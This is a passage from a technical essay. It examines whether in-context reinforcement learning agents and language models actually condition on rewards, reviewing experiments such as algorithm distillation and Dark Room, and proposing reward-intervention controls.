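*Reward Is Enough*, by a team at the University of Virginia, reports a clearer effect. The team had language models repeatedly attempt three tasks: combining four numbers to make 24, writing a coherent passage around four given sentences, and ScienceWorld. Within 50 attempts, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the number puzzles when it could see its earlier attempts and their rewards, compared with 49% when it made each attempt separately. Setting the rewards to zero made performance worse, but the team shows this only as curves and doesn't give the size of the drop.

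Both groups used ScienceWorld, so the choice of task can't be the whole explanation. The Virginia prompts gave a reward after every action, while Kwon's prompt described the rewards as totals for whole attempts. In one sample history from the Virginia prompts, turning attention to the water earned 66 of the 71 points, so the model could see which action had mattered. The model can use a total to choose which attempt to copy, but not which part of it, so removing totals should hurt performance less than removing rewards for each action.

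The Virginia team also used larger models and different instructions. They alternated between asking for something completely different and for a higher reward. Kwon asked only for code in his programming prompt, but in his ScienceWorld prompt he told the model to imitate attempts with high returns and avoid repeating poor ones. A lack of instructions therefore cannot explain the weak effect in ScienceWorld.

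In the number game, the scale ran from 0 to 3, and 0 meant that a step had made it impossible to reach 24. A history full of zeros therefore labelled even the model's good steps as hopeless. In the writing task, the scale began at 1, so 0 was outside the normal range. Some of the harm may come from false or unfamiliar feedback rather than the loss of useful feedback. Random rewards within the normal range would have been a better control.

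The main curves also show the best score so far rather than the score of the latest attempt, which favours variety. Suppose every attempt at a puzzle has a 5% chance of success, however much practice the model has had. With 50 independent attempts, it solves 92% of the puzzles. If it repeats itself so much that its 50 attempts amount to ten independent ones, it solves only 40%. Zero rewards could therefore lower the best score just by making the attempts more alike, even if the model had learned nothing about the puzzle from the true rewards. The team also plotted the scores of single attempts, which are better evidence because repetition alone can't lower their average.

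One of their experiments comes close to a bandit, because the model can tell how well it did only from the reward. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 scientific papers published after its training data ended, and had to reproduce their abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts averaged 0.44. The model reached 0.59 over 200 rounds when its prompt included its earlier attempts and their rewards.

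The model must have gained something from its history, but not necessarily knowledge of which guesses had scored well. Recall doesn't penalise extra words, so a model that writes more on each round will tend to score higher even if it ignores its rewards. A run with random rewards, or with a strict limit on length, would show whether the model was using its rewards or just writing more.

The team did randomise rewards in a study of the model's internal activity. They took five attempts at each of 100 writing tasks and randomly gave each attempt a reward label of 1 or 10. They then measured how strongly 2,048 of Qwen3-32B's attention heads, the transformer components that select which parts of the context to draw on, attended to each attempt. Attention correlated significantly with the reward label in 597 heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Some heads attended more to attempts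 labelled 10, and others to attempts labelled 1.

Only the reward labels changed, so the rewards must have caused these differences. With 500 observations per head, however, a correlation of about 0.09 is enough to be statistically significant, even though it explains less than 1% of the variation in attention. The result shows that rewards affect many parts of the network, but not that they change its output.

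### Representations and behaviour in a trained transformer

Rewards can also strongly affect an agent's behaviour while leaving much of its internal activity unchanged. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained small transformers to adapt. Each transformer received a list of transitions and their rewards from exploration it had not carried out itself, in effect a random walk through a maze. Given its current position, it then had to choose the best action. Unlike the method of Duan and Wang, the training was supervised, with the correct action as the target. In the test, the weights were frozen, and both the goal and the codes for each position were new.

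This set-up suits reward interventions. The random walk doesn't depend on the agent's choices, so an experimenter can alter the rewards without altering the rest of the history.

In a five-by-five grid, Fang and Rajan measured how closely the transformer's activations matched the layout of the grid. As the record of exploration grew, positions close together in the grid came to have similar activations. Setting every reward to zero made almost no difference to this result, because the transformer could infer the map without rewards from the order in which positions followed one another.

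The agent's behaviour must still have depended on reward. With the true rewards, it often went straight to the goal after a single rewarded visit in the record. Nothing else in the record marked the goal, since the codes were new and the random walk was no different at the goal than at any other position. Without rewards, the agent would have kept its map but couldn't have located the goal on it. Looking only at the match between the activations and the grid would have wrongly suggested that the agent didn't use rewards.

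The second task was a tree-shaped maze with seven levels and 127 positions, with the goal at the end of a branch. Here zeroing the rewards did reduce the match between the activations and the maze, although the broad branching pattern survived. It also made the agent default to moving towards the root from every other position.

Removing the rewards would seem to do almost no harm if an experimenter scored single actions, but enormous harm if they counted arrivals at the goal. The correct action is a turn into the left or right branch at only six positions in the maze, and a move towards the root at nearly all the others. An agent that always moves towards the root therefore chooses correctly at about 95% of positions but hardly ever reaches the goal.

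Moving the reward would be more informative than deleting it. The experimenter could keep the same random walk but assign the reward of 1 to visits to a different position. The altered record would look exactly like one from a maze with its goal there, so it would not be off-distribution. If the agent then went to that position, this would show that it uses reward to locate the goal. As with a transplant from a different task, the experimenter would know in advance which wrong destination to look for.

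### Imitating a learner

Another way to train a transformer to adapt is to have it imitate an agent that is learning. In algorithm distillation, which Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, introduced, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm first practises many separate tasks, and the experimenters save its whole history on each, from clumsy beginnings to good play. A transformer then trains to predict every action from the history before it:

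loss = − Σₜ log P(a(t) | earlier observations, actions and rewards, o(t))

To predict well, the transformer has to model how the learner improves. It is then tested on a new task with its weights frozen, and its context fills with its own attempts.

In Dark Room, one of the tasks, it is easy to tell whether an agent uses its rewards. The agent starts at the centre of a nine-by-nine room and has 20 steps per attempt. It can see its own coordinates but not the goal, and it earns 1 for every step it spends on the goal. If each of the 81 squares is equally likely to be the goal, an agent that ignores its rewards earns an average of 20/81 per attempt, or about 0.25, whatever route it takes. An agent that knows the goal can average about 16.5. As in a bandit, an average well above 0.25 proves that the agent uses its rewards, so no intervention is needed.

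The distilled transformers did improve over successive attempts, which led some readers to conclude that they had acquired a general reinforcement learning algorithm. *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a much simpler rule would be enough: if an earlier attempt ended with a reward, go to where that attempt ended, and otherwise wander about. The post points out that the training and test tasks differ only in the location of the goal, and that a single success reveals everything the agent needs to know.

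This is a good objection, but it concerns the kind of algorithm the transformer learned. The simple rule still uses reward, because the agent must distinguish attempts that earned a 1 from those that didn't. Altering the rewards could not show whether the transformer learned this rule or a general learning algorithm, since both would fail without true rewards. It would be more useful to test the agent on a different kind of task, such as one where it must collect keys and open boxes.

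Expert distillation, the paper's main comparison, may produce an agent that uses its history but not its rewards. Its transformer was trained only on the histories of experts that already knew the goal. In Dark Room, its performance stayed flat or got worse. The post suggests that it could not learn what a lack of reward means, because every training attempt ended in success. On that data, "go where the last attempt went" predicts the next action as well as a rule that checks the reward. The post's guess is that in the test the transformer picks a position and keeps returning to it, rewarded or not. If so, zeroing or flipping its rewards should make no difference, but moving the recorded end of the last attempt should redirect it.

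Laskin and colleagues also tested whether rewards could overcome a learned preference. They trained agents on ten-armed bandits in which the rewards were usually under odd-numbered arms, then tested them with the rewards usually under even-numbered arms. This changes the real payoffs as well as the agent's inputs. The distilled transformer did better on the reversed bandits than agents trained by Duan's method, although both did well when the odd arms were still better. An agent could have relied partly on its preference for odd arms in the familiar version, so success in the reversed version is better evidence that rewards were guiding its choices.

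### When something else reveals success

An agent may ignore its rewards because another cue was always reliable in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that follows a misleading partner despite negative reward. To interpret such a case, we first need to know whether the agent receives the reward as an input. If it doesn't, it cannot respond to the reward, and the same is true of OpenAI's robot hand. An agent that does receive the reward may still ignore it, like V, which follows the lamp even to the wrong arm. In either case, flipping the rewards would not change the agent's behavior. Training with partners who are sometimes wrong, like training with an unreliable lamp, would give the agent an incentive to use its rewards.

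The harder problem is an agent that learns from its successes and failures but detects them some other way. Suppose a chime sounds after every winning pull in the two-armed task. Agent S plays exactly like R, except that it listens for the chime and ignores the reward input. Agent E treats a pull as a win if either the reward or the chime indicates one. These are their average scores over ten pulls:

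| Agent | Intact | Reward input set to zero | Chime silenced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 9.5 | 5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| S | 9.5 | 9.5 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 5 |

All three agents adapt by learning which arm wins, but zeroing the reward input affects only R. S learns from outcomes without conditioning on reward, as an agent does when it reads its score off the screen. E can learn from either its rewards or the chime, so zeroing the rewards or silencing the chime alone does not lower its score, but doing both does. Experimenters therefore need to list every observation that reveals success and alter them separately and together.

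Such observations are common in the experiments above. In the number game, a failed attempt ends with a sum that visibly doesn't equal 24. In Kwon's programming problems, a capable model can often find the bug by reading the code. Laskin's agents also played a 3D water maze with a hidden platform. The reward was meant to be the only guide to the platform, but the platform rises once the agent finds it. If the agent's camera shows this, the agent could remember the place and return to it on every later attempt without using the reward input.
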